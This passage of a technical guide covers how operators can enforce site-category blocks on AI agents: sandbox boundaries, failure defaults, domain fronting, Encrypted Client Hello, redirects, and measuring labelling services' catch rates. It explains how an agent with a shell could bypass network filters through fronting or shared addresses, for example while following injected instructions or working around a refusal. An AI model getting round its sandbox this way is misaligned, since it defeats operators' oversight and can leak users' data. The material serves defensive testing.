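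The simplest way to cover the shell, the fetch tool and the local MCP servers together is to put the whole agent behind one boundary. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* lists several options, including containers, virtual machines and the sandbox runtime, a separate package that wraps the entire Claude Code process. GitHub Next runs the agent in a container and redirects all the container's web traffic to a filtering proxy, so individual programs need no configuration. On a cloud network, the operator must also route the agent's traffic through the firewall. AWS notes that the traffic otherwise goes straight to the internet.

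A boundary around the agent can't filter pages that a server outside it retrieves. When an agent uses the fetch tool in Anthropic's API, Anthropic's servers retrieve the page, so the operator's firewall would record only a connection to Anthropic. The operator has to use the tool's own domain filter or remove the tool. Claude Code's search tool also runs on Anthropic's servers, and its permission rules can't specify domains, so an administrator can only allow or deny all searches. Claude itself can exclude domains from a search, but that relies on the model's judgement, and the block is supposed to work without it.

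Search results can also contain page text. Claude Code's own search tool returns only titles and addresses, but an operator can add another search service through an MCP server, and some services return long extracts. The agent could then read part of a blocked page, or an injected instruction, without requesting the site. A hostname check would cover only the search provider's name. A proxy with TLS inspection might catch the text if the traffic passes through it and a content rule matches.

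Documentation may be wrong or out of date, so the list of routes needs testing. McCanna had Claude Code use several of its network tools in one session, then recorded each destination, what the connection carried, and whether the request came from his machine or through Anthropic. An operator can block a domain they own and ask the agent to reach it by every route on the list. Any request that gets through will appear in the domain's web server log, including one from a provider's server that the firewall missed. The agent has to run the commands itself, because commands a user types directly into Claude Code usually run outside the sandbox.

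### Decide what happens when the check fails

A check can fail closed, meaning the agent gets no access, or fail open, meaning the agent carries on without the check. Claude Code's fetch tool fails closed, but its shell sandbox can fail open. If the sandbox can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code runs the commands without the sandbox. An administrator can use the "failIfUnavailable" setting to make the program exit instead.

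The check also needs a default for missing settings. GitHub's *Network Permissions*, which covers agents that run in GitHub's automated workflows, describes a default that limits an agent with no network setting to basic infrastructure, such as certificate services and common software repositories.

| What goes wrong | What happens by default |
|---|---|
| Claude Code's fetch tool can't reach the blocklist server | The fetch fails |
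| Claude Code's shell sandbox can't start | Commands run without a sandbox |
| The sandbox runtime has no settings file | It starts, but blocks the network |
| The sandbox runtime's settings file is empty or invalid | It refuses to start |
| A GitHub workflow has no network setting | The agent can reach basic infrastructure only |

If the check fails closed, an outage at the categorization service will stop all of the agent's web work. An operator who uses the block only to reduce accidental visits could reasonably let the agent continue and log the failure. But a block used as a risk limit has to fail closed, because the agent may be under attack while the check is down.

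It is harder to find out how a product handles timeouts. AWS warns that category lookups may slow traffic, but its guide to the category keywords doesn't explain what happens to a connection when a lookup gets no answer. An operator should ask the supplier or test the product. The default for sites with no label is a separate setting, and a product may treat an unanswered lookup differently.

The check can also fail because its answer is out of date. Claude Code caches answers for five minutes, so a site that Anthropic has just added to the blocklist could stay open for that long. That delay is short compared with the time a service may take to notice that a site has changed. The policy can be out of date too. According to AWS, AgentCore reads browser policy files only when the operator creates the browser or starts the session, and later edits to the files have no effect. An administrator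 who adds a forbidden site to a managed policy therefore has to create the browser again.

A bug in Anthropic's sandbox runtime shows why an operator should test the defaults. The runtime permits only the domains on its list, so an empty list should block all network access. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an entry in the company's database of software flaws, versions before 0.0.16 did not properly enforce the network restriction when the policy named no allowed domains. Programs could then make requests outside the sandbox, even though the operator had chosen the strictest setting.

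GitLab rates the flaw's severity as low, at 2.3 out of 10, and so does Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, whose record *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) gives it 1.8 on a newer scale. GitLab assumes an attacker who already has high privileges on the machine and can expose only a little data. Its score may understate the risk for an agent that reads untrusted pages and can open the user's private files, if the operator was relying on the empty list to keep those files from leaving.

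Anthropic has fixed the bug, and the runtime now blocks the network when its settings file is missing. The program starts normally with or without the file, so Anthropic warns users not to treat a clean start as proof that their settings loaded. After every update, an operator should try a permitted site and a forbidden one, then repeat the test with the list empty, with the settings file missing and with the lookup server unreachable.

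## Check whether the name inspected is the site reached

A filter can check every request and fail closed, yet still look up the wrong name. Most filters take the hostname from the client's own traffic. That name is usually right because the client needs it to get the right page, but sometimes the filter approves one name and the agent receives content from another site.

To make an encrypted web request, a client normally sends the site's name in the DNS query that finds the server's address, in the SNI when it opens the connection, and in the Host header, a line inside the encrypted request that identifies the requested site. A DNS filter reads the query and an SNI firewall reads the SNI. On the network, only a proxy with TLS inspection can read the Host header. In an ordinary request all three names match, so it doesn't matter which one the filter reads.

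### Domain fronting

Domain fronting relies on content delivery networks (CDNs), companies whose servers store and deliver pages for many customers' sites. Suppose an operator permits news.example.com and blocks casino.example.net, and both sites use the same CDN. In a fronted request, the DNS query and the SNI name the news site, but the Host header names the casino. The firewall reads the news site's name and lets the connection through. The CDN's server decrypts the request, reads the Host header and returns the casino's page. The firewall's log records a visit to the news site, although that site's server received no request.

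Domain fronting comes from research on avoiding censorship. In *Blocking-resistant communication through domain fronting*, Fifield, Lan and colleagues (2015) described its use in the circumvention systems Tor, Lantern and Psiphon, which carried fronted traffic for thousands of people a day. A censor who can't tell fronted requests from ordinary ones has to allow them or block the outer site for everyone. *Domain Fronting*, an entry in MITRE's widely used catalogue of attack methods, describes how attackers also use the technique to hide where traffic is going.

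Fifield and colleagues explain that a CDN generally forwards requests only to its own customers' domains, so a fronted request using the news site's name would not reach a casino hosted elsewhere. This limit does little to prevent leaks, because an attacker who wants to collect stolen data can become a customer. Allowlists have the same weakness. If a permitted site uses a CDN that allows fronting, a hostname check can't stop a program from using it to reach that CDN's other customers.

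### What the large cloud providers changed

A CDN is well placed to stop domain fronting because its servers read both names. Google and Amazon moved to stop it in 2018. Duo's *Amazon joins Google in shutting down domain fronting* quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that fronting had never been a supported feature and had worked only because of "a quirk of our software stack".

Amazon found the change harder than it expected because some customers had legitimate reasons for the two names to differ. According to AWS's *Continually Enhancing Domain Security on Amazon CloudFront*, its CDN now checks whether the same account owns the connection's certificate and the site named in the request, instead of comparing the names. If the accounts differ, the server returns an error so the client can reconnect under the correct name.

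Microsoft took almost three years to extend its block on domain fronting to all Azure services. It announced the policy in March 2021 (Microsoft, *Securing our approach to domain fronting within Azure*, 2021) and began blocking fronting for newly created services in November 2022. It then loosened the rule to permit two different names if both belong to the same customer subscription (Microsoft, *Domain fronting update on Azure Front Door and Azure CDN*, 2023). The block applied to existing services from 22 January 2024.

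These announcements don't prove that fronting has stopped. *Assessing and Exploiting Domain Name Misinformation* (Anderson and McGrew, 2023) found a form of it that still worked on Amazon's CDN, which Amazon fixed after seeing a draft. Praetorian's *Domain fronting is dead long live domain fronting* later reported that the technique worked through some of Google's own services. *CensorLess* (2026), which describes a newer circumvention system, reports that Microsoft's platform for small hosted programs rejects mismatched names but some competing platforms accept them.

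### How many networks still permit it

The most-cited count is in *Measuring CDNs susceptible to Domain Fronting* (Subramani, Perdisci and Skafidas, 2023), which used ten days of DNS records from March 2023, gathered from two university networks and a public archive. The records contained 124,585 hostnames served by 38 CDNs, and the researchers found usable test files on 30 of them. They tested up to 25 domains per CDN and up to ten files per domain.

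For each test, the researchers requested a file normally, then again with an unrelated customer's domain name on the outside of the request. They counted the test as a success if both requests returned the same file and the unrelated site did not offer that file itself. Fronting worked on 22 of the 30 CDNs. On 16 of these it worked for every domain tested, and on the other six it worked for only some.

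The 73% is a share of CDN companies, not of websites, and some of those companies are far larger than others. Amazon's CDN, which served 63% of the domains in the sample, refused every fronted request. But the researchers had five or fewer domains to test on a few of the CDNs, so some of the eight that passed may have permitted fronting.

Anderson and McGrew's estimate, also from early 2023, is closer to what an operator needs. They calculated that at least 2.5% of the million most-queried domains, or about 25,000, could serve as the outer name in a fronted request. The true share was probably higher, because they covered only the 133,000 domains whose DNS records pointed to services they had tested.

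The two studies got very different results for Akamai, one of the largest CDNs. Subramani and colleagues succeeded in fronting with 13 of 25 domains, while Anderson and McGrew succeeded in under 2% of scans across a group of 58,821. Part of the gap may come from how successes were counted, as Subramani and colleagues counted a domain if any test involving it worked. Both studies also found that one company's servers could behave differently from each other. CDN operators told Subramani's team that only new customers had protection by default. Knowing which CDN a permitted site uses is therefore not enough to rule out fronting, and some sites use several CDNs at once.

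The figure of 22 is probably too high now. Fronting had worked for every domain tested on Fastly, but Fastly warned the Tor Project that it would forbid fronting on a shared part of its network from 27 February 2024, according to a message in the Tor Project's *Fastly to block domain fronting in February 2024*. There doesn't seem to be a newer count of the same kind, and *Domain Decoupling Attack* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, August 2026) still cites the 2023 result.

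### One address, many sites

Wang and colleagues measured a related gap in some DNS filters. Microsoft's Zero Trust DNS for Windows, for example, prevents software from bypassing the filter by connecting directly to a numerical address, as it can with ordinary DNS filters. It blocks every outgoing connection except those to addresses that the resolver has returned for permitted names. But one address may serve thousands of sites, so allowing connections to it for one site also allows connections to the others.

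The researchers checked 1,069,048 domains, most of them from a list of the million most popular. For 84.6% of them, a client that connected to the domain's address and asked for a different site by name received that site's page. The SNI and the Host header matched, unlike in domain fronting, so a CDN that compares them would not detect this. Outside CDNs, 92.8% of domains accepted a connection made in another site's name. The busiest single address hosted 16,985 of the exposed domains, so an operator who blocked that address instead of individual names would block all of them.

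Wang and colleagues scanned from one location with no filter in place, so their percentages show how often a bypass may be possible, not how often a real filter fails. They also tested five filtering and monitoring products in a laboratory. Zero Trust DNS blocked a direct attempt to reach the forbidden site, but let the machine reach it once the machine was allowed to use the address that site shared with a permitted one. Only Suricata, set to drop traffic by SNI, blocked the forbidden site and left the permitted one open. This supports AWS's advice to pair a DNS filter with an SNI firewall, although Suricata could separate the two sites only while the SNI was readable.

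### Encrypted Client Hello

Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) encrypts the real hostname so that only the hosting provider can read it. The unencrypted part of the client's first message contains a public name belonging to the provider instead. An SNI firewall can therefore identify the provider the agent is contacting, but not the site. If the firewall looks up the public name, it gets the label for the provider's own domain. The operator can only allow or block all of that provider's ECH traffic.

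ECH is a privacy feature, and an agent's browser may use it without anybody intending to avoid a filter. The Internet Engineering Task Force published it as a Proposed Standard in March 2026 (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, 2026). Feisty Duck's *ECH is done but can we make it work* reports that the major browsers support it and that OpenSSL, the encryption software on most web servers, added support in version 4.0.

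So far, server-side use of Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) depends almost entirely on Cloudflare. Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues scanned more than 13 million domains and found 1.1 million with ECH, about 8%. Cloudflare controlled 99.99% of these. About one in five Firefox clients started an ECH connection each day. Cloudflare refused every fronted request in both 2023 studies, so ECH can hide visits to sites that fronting could not have reached.

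Rescorla and colleagues mention that an operator who manages the agent's machine can turn ECH off through company policy, or intercept and decrypt the connections. Clients usually get the ECH encryption keys through DNS, so the operator's resolver can also withhold them, but this works only if the agent has to use that resolver. *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello* (2026), a set of slides from the Hasso Plattner Institute, makes the related point that ECH protects users' privacy only if the DNS lookup is private too.

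Refusing every connection that appears to use ECH would be a mistake, because it would block ordinary visits to sites without ECH. Under the standard, clients should send a dummy ECH field when they have no key for a site. If an intercepting proxy doesn't support ECH, the connection fails unless the client trusts the proxy's certificate for the public name, in which case the client may reconnect without ECH.

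ECH does not affect a check inside the browser or the fetch tool, so an operator whose agent only browses can keep the category check in the browser.

### Redirects and relayed pages

A redirect is a reply that sends the client to another address. Link shorteners, login pages and advertisements routinely use redirects, so an agent can leave a permitted site even when no one intends harm. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives redirects as a reason not to rely on lists of trusted sites. If the check covers only the first domain, an attacker can sometimes use a link on a trusted site to send the agent to one the attacker controls. OpenAI instead allows automatic fetching only of exact addresses that an independent crawler has already seen in public.

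Whether a redirect defeats the block depends on where the check happens. A firewall on the agent's network checks the new site like any other, because the client has to connect to it. The risk is greater with a fetch tool that checks only the address it was given and then follows redirects itself, especially if the tool runs on a provider's servers, outside the operator's firewall. The operator can test this with two domains of their own by permitting one, blocking the other and asking the agent to open a link on the permitted domain that redirects to the blocked one.

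Rechecking each address stops the agent from loading a forbidden page at the end of the chain, provided that the page's site is labelled correctly. It cannot undo requests the agent has already sent, so if the first link contained private data, the first site has that data even if the check blocks the second site.

Relayed pages are harder to catch because the agent never connects to the forbidden site. A translation service or web archive fetches the page and shows it under its own hostname, so the filter applies the relay's category. An agent researching an old news story might open an archived copy of a blocked page by accident. CDNs can also act as relays. Wei, of George Mason University, showed that a CDN customer can present another site's content under their own domain. The address, the SNI and the Host header then all name the permitted domain, so a filter that compares them finds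 no discrepancy.

The operator can block translation services and archives, by category or by name, if the task doesn't need them. A category lookup on a relay's name would still permit the relay if the categorization service has filed it under something harmless, though a content rule or classifier on a decrypting proxy might recognize the page.

### What the makers of agent tools acknowledge

The makers of two tools for confining agents warn about domain fronting in their documentation. Claude Code's built-in proxy can't rule out fronting because it relies on the hostname that the client supplies, and Anthropic warns that code inside the sandbox could use fronting to reach hosts outside the allowlist. This matters because the sandbox is supposed to contain programs that an agent runs after an attacker has manipulated the agent, and such a program may supply a false hostname. Anthropic describes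 stronger isolation as an active area of development.

Docker's *Network policies*, part of the manual for a product that runs agents in small virtual machines, likewise warns that fronting may get past the product's filter, and calls this inherent to HTTPS proxying. Docker's proxy decrypts traffic by default, but the operator can exempt sites that won't work with decryption, and the manual says the proxy can't detect fronting on those connections. This suggests that it may detect some fronting on the others, but the manual doesn't say that it compares the names, so an operator would have to ask Docker or test it.

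Docker's newer *Policies* page doesn't mention fronting, but that doesn't show the weakness is gone. The page repeats both companies' warning about permitting broad domains such as github.com, which carry the same risk as the huggingface.co approval described earlier. An attacker who can use an account on a permitted site doesn't need fronting.

### Match the defence to the mismatch

An operator who uses the block to reduce accidental visits should deal with redirects, ECH and relays first, because an agent can run into all three while doing its job. Domain fronting hardly ever happens by accident, because it needs a program that sets the SNI and the Host header separately. A browser takes both from the address it is opening, so an agent that can only click and type can't normally set them to unrelated sites.

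An agent with a shell could write that program itself, so nobody would need to install malware. It might do so because it was following injected instructions or looking for a way around a refusal. Whether the agent can run its own code is therefore a better guide to the risk of fronting than the number of CDNs that permit it.

| Mismatch | Can it happen by accident? | Main defence | What remains open |
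|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect | Yes, often | Check every address in the chain | Data sent to the first site; wrong or missing labels |
| ECH | Yes | Check in the browser, or turn ECH off | Programs that use their own settings and resolver |
| Relayed page | Yes | Block relays, or inspect page content | Relays with a harmless label; text that the content rule misses |
| Shared address | Rarely | Add an SNI firewall to the DNS filter | Connections that use ECH |
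| Domain fronting | Hardly ever | Decrypt the traffic and check the Host header | Sites exempt from decryption; relays |

Decryption is the only defence in the table that lets the operator's own filter read the Host header, and it has the certificate and privacy drawbacks already described. A proxy that decrypts traffic must also apply the category rule to the name in that header, so the operator should ask the supplier which name the rule uses.

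It is better for the proxy to look up the category of both names and refuse the request if either is forbidden. In the earlier example, it would find the casino's name in the Host header and block the request. Refusing every request whose two names differ would be simpler, but it would break some legitimate traffic. Browsers sometimes reuse an open connection for a second hostname covered by the same certificate, and Amazon and Microsoft both made allowances for customers with several domains. Checking both categories would still let a newspaper serve its pictures from a second permitted hostname.

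Checking both categories isn't enough to prevent leaks. The rule would let a request through to an attacker's collection site if the site had a harmless label, or if it had no label and the default permitted unlabelled sites. An operator who needs a risk limit should apply an allowlist to the Host header as well as the SNI, and keep the list of sites exempt from decryption as short as possible.

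## Measure how many forbidden sites the labels catch

A filter can look up the right hostname and still let a forbidden site through if the categorization service has given the site a harmless label or none. Suppliers often advertise how many sites they have labelled, but an operator needs to know what share of forbidden sites the labels catch, and will usually have to measure it.

### Coverage, catch rate and precision

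Coverage and catch rate are simple ratios, and a third ratio, precision, describes the sites that the block refuses:

- Coverage = sites with a meaningful label ÷ all sites checked
- Catch rate = forbidden sites that the block refuses ÷ all forbidden sites checked
- Precision = forbidden sites that the block refuses ÷ all sites that the block refuses

In the earlier piracy example, the service filed 700 of 1,000 pirate sites under piracy. Suppose it also files 50 lawful sites there. The filter then blocks 750 sites, and its precision is 700 ÷ 750, or 93%. A filter with high precision can still miss most pirate sites. If it blocked one pirate site and nothing else, its precision would be 100%.

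Coverage limits the catch rate only if both figures refer to the same sites. If a service has labelled 90% of pirate sites, a block that permits unlabelled sites can catch at most 90% of them. But suppliers usually quote coverage for the whole web, which gives neither a maximum nor a minimum catch rate for forbidden sites. A service could label nearly every site and still put most pirate sites under "entertainment". It could also label a small part of the web and catch most pornography, if its users cared about that category.

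### The 2020 audit

Both situations appear in *Mis-shapes, Mistakes, Misfits* by Vallina, Le Pochat and colleagues (2020), the largest public comparison of these services. They examined 13 services and collected labels from 11, leaving out DMOZ and Curlie, two volunteer-run web directories. They took their list of 4,424,142 hostnames from the daily rankings published in September 2019 by Alexa, a since-discontinued index of popular sites.

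The table gives coverage by popularity for six of the services:

| Service | Top 1,000 | 10,001 to 100,000 | 100,001 to 1 million | Beyond 1 million | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee | 100% | 98% | 97% | 94% | 94% |
| FortiGuard | 100% | 99% | 97% | 93% | 94% |
| Forcepoint | 98% | 90% | 73% | 48% | 53% |
| Bitdefender | 93% | 73% | 48% | 27% | 32% |
| OpenDNS | 78% | 19% | 9% | 16% | 15% |
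| Dr.Web | 16% | 6% | 4% | 7% | 6% |

About 82% of the hostnames ranked below the first million, so the last column mostly reflects obscure sites. A buyer who tested Forcepoint on a few dozen famous sites would have found labels for almost all of them and learned little about its coverage of obscure ones. The researchers attribute the high coverage of McAfee and FortiGuard to automated classification. OpenDNS relied on volunteers to propose and vote on labels, and the volunteers could not keep up with new domains.

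To test whether the labels were useful for blocking, Vallina and colleagues assembled 3,519 pornography and gambling sites and 24,825 advertising and tracking domains. For each service, they counted how many had any label and how many had a label related to the subject. The second count is close to a catch rate.

| Service | Adult and gambling: any label | Adult and gambling: relevant label | Advertising and tracking: any label | Advertising and tracking: relevant label |
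|---|---|---|---|---|
| FortiGuard | 99.8% | 98.8% | 78.7% | 7.7% |
| McAfee | 99.1% | 97.6% | 70.8% | 3.7% |
| Forcepoint | 97.1% | 94.9% | 51.6% | 15.1% |
| Dr.Web | 92.5% | 92.4% | 9.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenDNS | 88.2% | 88.0% | 16.9% | 3.9% |
| Bitdefender | 83.5% | 65.8% | 32.0% | 2.8% |

Coverage was a poor guide to the catch rate for both OpenDNS and FortiGuard. OpenDNS labelled only 15% of all hostnames but recognized 88.0% of the adult and gambling sites, while FortiGuard labelled 94% but recognized only 7.7% of the advertising and tracking domains.

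Bitdefender had labelled 83.5% of the adult and gambling sites, but about 620 of them had a label unrelated to the subject. Across the services, the labels usually given instead were video sharing and streaming media. These are often technically correct, but they don't get a site blocked if the operator permits streaming. Some services labelled adult sites as malicious or spam, and a block would still catch those sites if the operator had also forbidden these categories.

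The advertising result shows that a catch rate for one category may not hold for another. Many of the errors involved tracking subdomains. For example, every service that labelled tracking.eurosports.com described it as news, media or sport. The researchers did not test piracy, so an operator can't use their figures for adult sites to judge how well these services would catch pirate sites.

Even the adult and gambling figures may be too high. The gambling sites came from three government websites, in Spain, Belgium and the Isle of Man, which presumably list licensed companies. An unlicensed casino that changes its domain often is probably harder to catch. The figures also count a site as caught if it has any related label, so an operator who forbids "Pornography" but not "Nudity" will block fewer sites than were counted.

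The figures for Forcepoint and Bitdefender may understate what a paying customer would have received. The researchers queried McAfee, FortiGuard and OpenDNS directly, but got the labels of Forcepoint, Bitdefender and Dr.Web through VirusTotal, a website that gathers results from many security companies. When they checked this route with Trend Micro, it labelled 98% of the 10,000 most popular sites when queried directly and 27% through VirusTotal. They suspect that VirusTotal used an older Trend Micro product.

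### Inherited and outdated labels

Many labels describe a site's host rather than the site. About 13% of the hostnames were subdomains, and three-quarters of these belonged to the blogging services blogspot.com, wordpress.com and tumblr.com. OpenDNS, McAfee and FortiGuard labelled over 99% of the subdomains, but at least 97% of the subdomains had the same label as their parent domain. Vallina and colleagues concluded that the labelling services passed the parent's label down without considering the subdomain's content. A blog full of links to pirated films would therefore count towards coverage but be labelled as a blog.

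To measure how often labels change, the researchers rechecked 2,000 domains for each service, half of them previously unlabelled. McAfee had since labelled 88 of its 1,000 unlabelled domains, FortiGuard 53 and OpenDNS two. Six other services had labelled none. Among the 1,000 domains that already had labels, McAfee had changed 15 and FortiGuard ten, mostly to add or remove a warning that the site was malicious. Existing labels should rarely need to change, because most sites keep the same subject, but a site that a service has missed may stay unlabelled for a long time.

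Volunteer labels can be very old. Users submitted most of the OpenDNS labels in 2008 and 2009, and the share that moderators approved fell sharply from 2009.

The documentation may also be out of date. The researchers found at least one undocumented category in every service whose documentation they could compare, except Symantec. McAfee was still using six categories that its guide had listed as deprecated since 2010. An operator who chooses categories from the manual could miss one that the service uses, so choosing from the labels in the logs is safer.

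### Why labellers disagree

A catch rate depends on people agreeing which sites are forbidden. Vallina and colleagues tested their own agreement by labelling 200 hostnames with the OpenDNS categories. Two labellers disagreed on 35.5% of the sites. After a third person reviewed the disputed ones, at least two people agreed on 90.5% of all 200, but the final labels matched those of OpenDNS only 71% of the time.

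Disagreement on a typical block would probably be lower, because the researchers deliberately included 50 sites on which McAfee and OpenDNS disagreed and left out sensitive subjects such as nudity, drugs and weapons. Most people can recognize a pornography site, but it is harder to decide whether a tourist board that advertises casinos belongs under gambling, and the researchers encountered such sites.

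The services also disagreed with each other. Normalized mutual information between separate services' labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.42, on a scale where 0 means the labels are unrelated and 1 means one service's label always determines the other's. Differing labels may both be right, because one service may describe a site's subject and another its security risk.

A newer study compares services that answer more similar questions. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (Smith, Grossman and colleagues, 2026) covers DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science and Oracle, which all tell advertisers which pages to avoid. The study found ratings for 3,219 articles on 51 news domains. When two companies had rated the same article, they disagreed 22.98% of the time on whether it was safe. Of the 89 articles that all three had rated, 41.57% had conflicting ratings, but all 89 came from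 Forbes.

Part of this disagreement comes from the companies' different lists of categories, so Smith and colleagues also compared categories that matched. When at least one company had flagged an article for a category, the others failed to agree in 231 of 369 cases (62.60%), including 27 of 31 for hate speech. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, averaged 0.53 across the matching categories, below the usual minimum of 0.67 for even tentative conclusions.

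If two services use the same definition and only one flags a page, at least one of them is wrong. Some errors were obvious, such as Integral Ad Science rating an article about a Samsung phone update as high risk for drugs. But news stories are an unusually hard test, because a report on a crime is neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe for an advertiser. The study shows that modern automated labels can still be unreliable for individual pages and loosely defined subjects, but not that a filter would miss 60% of pornography sites.

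An operator could use two services and refuse a site if either gives it a forbidden label. In the 2020 audit, OpenDNS missed 12% of the adult and gambling sites and Bitdefender missed 34.2%. If their errors were unrelated, about 4% of these sites would get past both. The real figure would probably be higher, because obscure sites are hard for both services to find. Using both would also block more legitimate sites. The operator can learn the benefit only by testing both services on the same sample.

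### Tests of commercial filters since 2020

No study of comparable size seems to have replaced the 2020 audit. Bozzolan, Calzavara and Cazzaro explain in *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements* (2025, since updated) why outsiders would find the audit hard to repeat. As of 2026, most services offer no free interface for automated queries, and McAfee forbids automated collection. The free version of Cloudflare's category service allows 100 requests a month, so labelling 10,000 sites with it would take about eight years. These limits matter less to a paying customer who wants to test one service on a few hundred sites.

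Consumer testing laboratories publish smaller studies, mostly of adult content. AV-Comparatives' *DNS Test 2025* (2025) reports how six free DNS filters handled 1,000 adult sites in July 2025:

| DNS filter | Adult sites blocked |
|---|---|
| Yandex Family DNS | 92% |
| CleanBrowsing | 84% |
| DNS4EU | 83% |
| NextDNS | 68% |
| dns0.eu | 66% |
| Control D | 52% |

Two products could differ by 40 percentage points even though all six had their adult filter turned on. The laboratory tested only free versions, so a company's paid service might do better.

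Parental control software has higher published scores. Kaspersky Safe Kids blocked 96.8% of 1,000 adult sites in AV-Comparatives' *Parental Control Certification* (2025), and Fortinet's FortiClient blocked 96.3% in AV-Comparatives' *Parental Control Review 2026* (2026). But AV-Comparatives publishes results only for products that pass, and two of the four products submitted that year passed, according to its *Parental Control Certification Test 2026* (2026).

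AV-Comparatives' *Parental Control Certification Test 2024* (2024) required products to block 98% of adult sites and announced that the pass mark would fall to 95% from 2025. Both scores above would have failed under the old rule. FortiClient had blocked 99.1% in AV-Comparatives' *Parental Control Review 2023* (2023). The fall to 96.3% is too large to be sampling error alone, but the later set of sites may have been harder.

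These products probably perform best on adult content. In AV-TEST's *Kaspersky Safe Kids Parental Control Test 2026* (2026), the Windows version blocked 98.6% of adult sites but averaged 93% across all the categories tested. The Android version blocked 96.6% of adult sites and averaged 86%. Both versions probably use the same labels, and if they do, the difference comes from how the product applies them on each system. A catch rate therefore depends on the whole installation, including where the check runs, as well as the label database.

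None of these tests covers the two products described at the beginning. Neither the categories in AWS Network Firewall nor Anthropic's list of blocked sites seems to have a public catch rate.

### Labels from language models

A language model can read a site and assign a category without special training, so it could label sites that a service has missed. Bozzolan and colleagues tested five models that run on a single graphics processor, using 3,785 sites in 13 broad categories. Meta's muse-glimmer did best, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.71, which is the number of labels shared by the model and the reference list divided by the number that appear in either. An older classifier built for the purpose scored 0.60. Muse-glimmer did much worse when given only the sites' addresses, scoring at most 0.59.

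The reference list was incomplete. When the researchers checked 150 of its sites by hand, only 57% had exactly the right set of labels, and another 31% were missing some valid labels. Some of the models' labels that were counted as errors were therefore correct.

The same researchers then had two models look for pornography among the 10,000 most popular sites in Tranco, a ranking widely used in research. They checked a sample of the results by hand. The last column projects their findings onto each whole group:

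| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Meta's muse-glimmer | Sites | Checked | Adult sites among those checked | Estimated adult sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Adult | 482 | 50 | 49 | 472 |
| Adult | Not adult | 101 | 73 | 10 | 14 |
| Not adult | Adult | 50 | 44 | 31 | 35 |
| Not adult | Not adult | 9,367 | 150 | 0 | 0 |

These counts imply about 521 adult sites, of which gpt-oss caught 93% and muse-glimmer 97%. Their precision was about 83% and 95%, respectively. The researchers report accuracy, the share of all sites that a model classified correctly, as 98.7% and 99.6%. Accuracy is a poor guide because a model that answered "not adult" every time would score about 95% without catching any adult sites.

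The results are comparable to those of the better commercial filters, but they cover only popular sites, which the models may have known from their training. Muse-glimmer took about 20 seconds per site on average and gpt-oss about four, so an operator would probably want to label sites in advance instead of making the agent wait.

Labelling is harder with finer categories. *Order from Chaos* (Kamen, 2025) tested ten models on 8,660 news texts with 690 advertising categories. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had the highest recall, at 87%, but it assigned about ten categories per text where human annotators assigned four, and only 40% of its labels were correct. The exact values need caution because the paper's summary gives an average recall of 45%, which is lower than every figure in its results table. The models are also old. Still, any labeller that assigns more categories will catch more forbidden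 sites but also cause more permitted sites to be wrongly refused.

A filter that accepts only confident answers leaves some sites without a label. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) had GPT-4o classify 4,266 domains for *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* and used only the 3,245 with a confidence of at least 0.90 in their analysis of content types. A filter with the same threshold would have left 24% of those domains unlabeled.

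### A sampling test

An operator can measure the catch rate on a sample of a few hundred forbidden sites. The sample must not come from the supplier, because its service already labels the sites on its own list. The operator could start with regulators' lists for gambling and, for piracy, court orders that require internet providers to block named sites. Suppliers may use these public lists too, so the operator should add sites found independently, for example by running the agent's usual searches and having people review the results. A language model can also pick candidates from a public ranking, as long as a person confirms them.

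Before testing, the operator should write down what counts as forbidden and have two people judge each candidate site, with a third to settle disputes. They should remove dead sites and count near-identical copies as one site, because testing 200 copies of one pirate site shows little about whether the labels catch others. Illegal abuse material needs a separate arrangement with the supplier, since staff may not lawfully search for it.

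The test should go through the installed block, using the same routes as the agent. A label from the supplier's public lookup page may differ from the one the product uses, as the Trend Micro comparison showed. For every site that gets through, the tester should record the label, because the remedy depends on it:

| What the log shows | What to change |
|---|---|
| No label | The default rule for uncategorized sites |
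| A permitted category | Block the site by name, report it, or forbid that category as well |
| A forbidden category | The rule or the position of the check, since the label was right |
| No entry | The route, since the request avoided the check |

If the block refuses all 300 sites in a random sample, the true miss rate could still be above zero. At a miss rate of m, the chance of catching all 300 is (1 − m) to the power of 300. That chance is 4.9% when m is 1%, so the operator can say with about 95% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than 1%. When a test has no misses, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of sites, so getting it down to 0.1% would take about 3,000 sites without a miss. One miss in 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

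In the pornography search, Bozzolan and colleagues checked 150 of the 9,367 sites that both models had rejected and found no adult sites, though they acknowledge that the models may have missed some among the rest. The 95% upper limit for that group is about 2%, or about 185 adult sites. If there were that many, muse-glimmer's catch rate would be about 72% instead of 97%. Random checks of permitted sites are an inefficient way to find misses when forbidden sites are rare, so it is better to start from a list of forbidden sites.

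If the test finds misses, the operator can calculate a Wilson interval, which works reasonably well for small samples. With n sites, a share p missed, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

FortiClient's 37 misses in 1,000 sites, for example, give an interval of 2.7% to 5.1%.

The operator should split the sample by popularity and language, because a single average can hide a weak spot. AV-TEST's 2023 test used 7,500 sites in six languages, according to Kaspersky, whose product took part. A smaller test might look like this, with invented results:

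| Group | Sites tested | Missed | 95% interval for the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular, English | 100 | 1 | 0.2% to 5.4% |
| Popular, other languages | 100 | 4 | 1.6% to 9.8% |
| Obscure, English | 100 | 8 | 4.1% to 15.0% |
| Obscure, other languages | 100 | 25 | 17.5% to 34.3% |

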